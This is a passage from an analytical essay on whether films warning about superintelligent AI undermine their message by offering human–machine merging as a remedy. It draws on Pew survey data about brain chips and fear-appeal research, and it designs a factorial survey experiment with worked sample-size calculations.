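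Many people also don't want what the message offers. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) asked Americans about brain chips that would let people process information faster and more accurately. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*, Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in the first week of November 2021. Of these, 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society and 13% a good one. For themselves, 78% would not want such a chip and 20% would. When Pew asked a similar question in 2016, about two-thirds didn't want one.

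These figures predate Neuralink's first human implant, and opinions may have shifted since. The 2024 YouGov survey that Vogels cites shows little sign of growing enthusiasm, with 11% of Americans saying they would consider a brain implant. That isn't necessarily a fall from Pew's 20%, because Pew asked people to imagine that a chip with a specific benefit was available.

Opinion depends heavily on what the implant is for. In Pew's survey, 77% favoured using implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured using them to treat age-related mental decline. Only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought, while 42% opposed them. Film-makers who begin with a patient and end with a thinking chip therefore move from a use that most people support to one that most don't want for themselves.

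Pew's respondents disliked brain chips and also doubted that they would help. Only 24% thought that widespread use of the chips would improve people's decisions, while 31% thought it would make decisions worse and 42% expected no real change. People who doubt that a chip would improve decisions will probably also doubt that it would help anyone control a superintelligence. Six in ten thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. Frightened viewers who think this way may see merging as a second threat rather than a way out.

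In the same survey, 59% said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said so about chips that didn't require surgery. Getting an implant is also a one-time action, and fear appeals work best when they recommend one-time actions. But the experiments that found this used actions like getting vaccinated, which people could do that week.

If Witte's theory is right, a frightened viewer who hears about merging will tend to avoid the subject, deny the danger or resent the film. The 2015 analysis suggests a milder result, because warnings without efficacy statements still worked, only less well. Both predictions are uncertain, partly because "worked" is ambiguous. Researchers normally count a fear appeal as successful when people move towards what it recommends. A combined message could meet that standard by making more people want implants, yet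 leave them less interested in a treaty or in safety tests.

### Hope that asks for nothing

A defender of these films could reply that they aren't calls to action, so it hardly matters that viewers can't get an implant. The idea of merging gives viewers hope, and people who believe the story can end well may be more willing to think about the danger. They can leave the engineering to engineers.

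There is some support for this, since the hopeful article in Johanna's experiment did not seem to make readers passive. But that article described efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and readers could support those efforts. The hope of merging is more like telling a smoker that doctors will be able to replace his lungs in 2045. He might well feel better and listen more calmly to the facts about smoking, but he would also have less reason to stop.

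In Witte's theory, this sort of relief may be a form of denial, which is one of the ways people control fear. But relying on a promised rescue isn't denial if the rescue is likely to come. Whether the hope of merging is harmless therefore depends on whether merging would keep people in control, and the evidence for that is poor. The hope also appeals only to people who like what it promises. Cave, Dihal and Coughlan found more excitement than concern about a longer life, so the promise of longevity probably comforts more viewers than the chip does.

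### A guide and a movement to join

The Center for Humane Technology takes a more practical approach on its page for people who have seen *The AI Doc*. It imagines them asking "what now?" and offers a downloadable discussion guide. It also offers an "AI Roadmap" of laws, design standards and social norms, as well as a campaign called the Human Movement, which it describes as "how ordinary people get a seat at the table".

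Self-efficacy should be high, since anyone can download a guide or join a mailing list. Response efficacy is much less certain. The Center's claim about a seat at the table is an efficacy statement of the kind Tannenbaum and colleagues studied, but the Center gives no example there of a law or company decision that members have changed. The remedy is easy partly because each person does so little, and someone whose fear eases after joining may wrongly feel that she has dealt with the danger.

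The remedies also don't closely match the film's most frightening claim. The Center lists seven principles, including testing products before release, making companies liable for harm and protecting meaningful work. None mentions extinction or superintelligence. The principle on international limits comes nearest, but its stated reason is that people could use AI as a weapon to "surveil, manipulate, and destabilize". A viewer who is afraid that everyone will die might reasonably ask how a ban on chatbots that imitate people would help. One plausible answer is that a public which wins small rules will find it easier to win large ones, though campaigners for small rules would say this whether or not it was true.

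Even so, the Center's page recommends things a viewer can do that evening, and the combined message does not. It should also be easier to find out whether they work. If 100,000 people join a movement and no legislator changes a vote, the organisers will eventually notice, whereas nobody can check before the 2040s whether merging saves anyone.

### An experiment with four groups

The experiments on warnings about AI don't show how offering a merger with machines changes the warnings' effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, no participant read about both extinction and benefits. Johanna's design comes closer because it included an article that mixed warning with hope, but the hope was that the disaster could be prevented.

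Researchers could borrow that design and replace the hopeful article with an invitation to merge. Participants would each read two short passages. One group would get a warning and an offer of merger, a second the warning and a neutral passage, a third the offer and a neutral passage, and a fourth two neutral passages. Everyone would then rate their support for an international treaty on AI from 0 to 100. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

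| | No offer | Offer of merger |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 | 50 |
| Warning | 56 | 53 |

The warning adds six points on its own and three when the offer comes with it. The difference, −3, is the *interaction*, which measures how the offer changes the warning's effect. Researchers who compared only people who read both passages with people who read neither would find a three-point rise and conclude that the combined message works, without learning that the offer had halved the warning's effect.

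If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, three points is a standardised effect of 0.15. This is a sensible size to plan for, because the interaction would be about 0.15 if offering a way out halved the average fear appeal's effect of 0.29.

The number of people the experiment needs depends on the effect it has to detect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time. With *n* people in each group, and answers measured in standard deviations, the standard error of each group's average is 1/√n.

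To estimate the main effect of the warning, researchers compare the two groups that read it with the two that didn't. Each side averages two groups, and the standard error of the difference comes to 1/√n. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so the errors of all four averages add up without any averaging, and its standard error is 2/√n. The numbers needed are therefore:

- Main effect of 0.15: n = (2.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 350 per group, or 1,400 people in all
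- Interaction of 0.15: n = (2 × 2.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 1,400 per group, or 5,600 people in all

Detecting the interaction takes four times as many people because its standard error is twice as large. Johanna had 1,200 participants, or about 300 per group if the groups were equal, so a study of that size would probably miss an interaction of 0.15. The 5,600 people needed to detect it is not an unreasonable number, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their largest experiment. But if the warning alone had an effect of only 0.15 and the offer halved it, the interaction would be 0.075, and detecting it would take more than 22,000 people.

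A fifth group should read the warning and a request to write to a legislator in support of a treaty. Without this group, researchers could learn that merging is a poor remedy to offer, but not whether a feasible remedy works better. With 1,400 people in each group, comparing this group with the one that read the warning and the merger offer could detect a difference of about 0.11.

Each passage should come in several versions, so that one badly written invitation doesn't decide the result. The researchers should preregister support for the treaty as the main outcome, then ask participants whether merging would work, whether they could do it, whether they would want to, and whether they found the text manipulative. At the end, the researchers could offer everyone the chance to message a legislator and count how many do. A second survey a month later would show whether any effects lasted. If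 70% of participants answered it, each group would need to start with 2,000 people to keep 1,400.

The extra questions would help explain an interaction. Suppose people who read the warning with the offer support the treaty less than people who read the warning alone. If they also worry less about AI, the offer has probably reassured them. If they think the danger is exaggerated and the text manipulative, Witte's fear control is the better explanation. If the offer makes no difference to support for the treaty, critics of combined messages should stop assuming that it does, at least for short texts.
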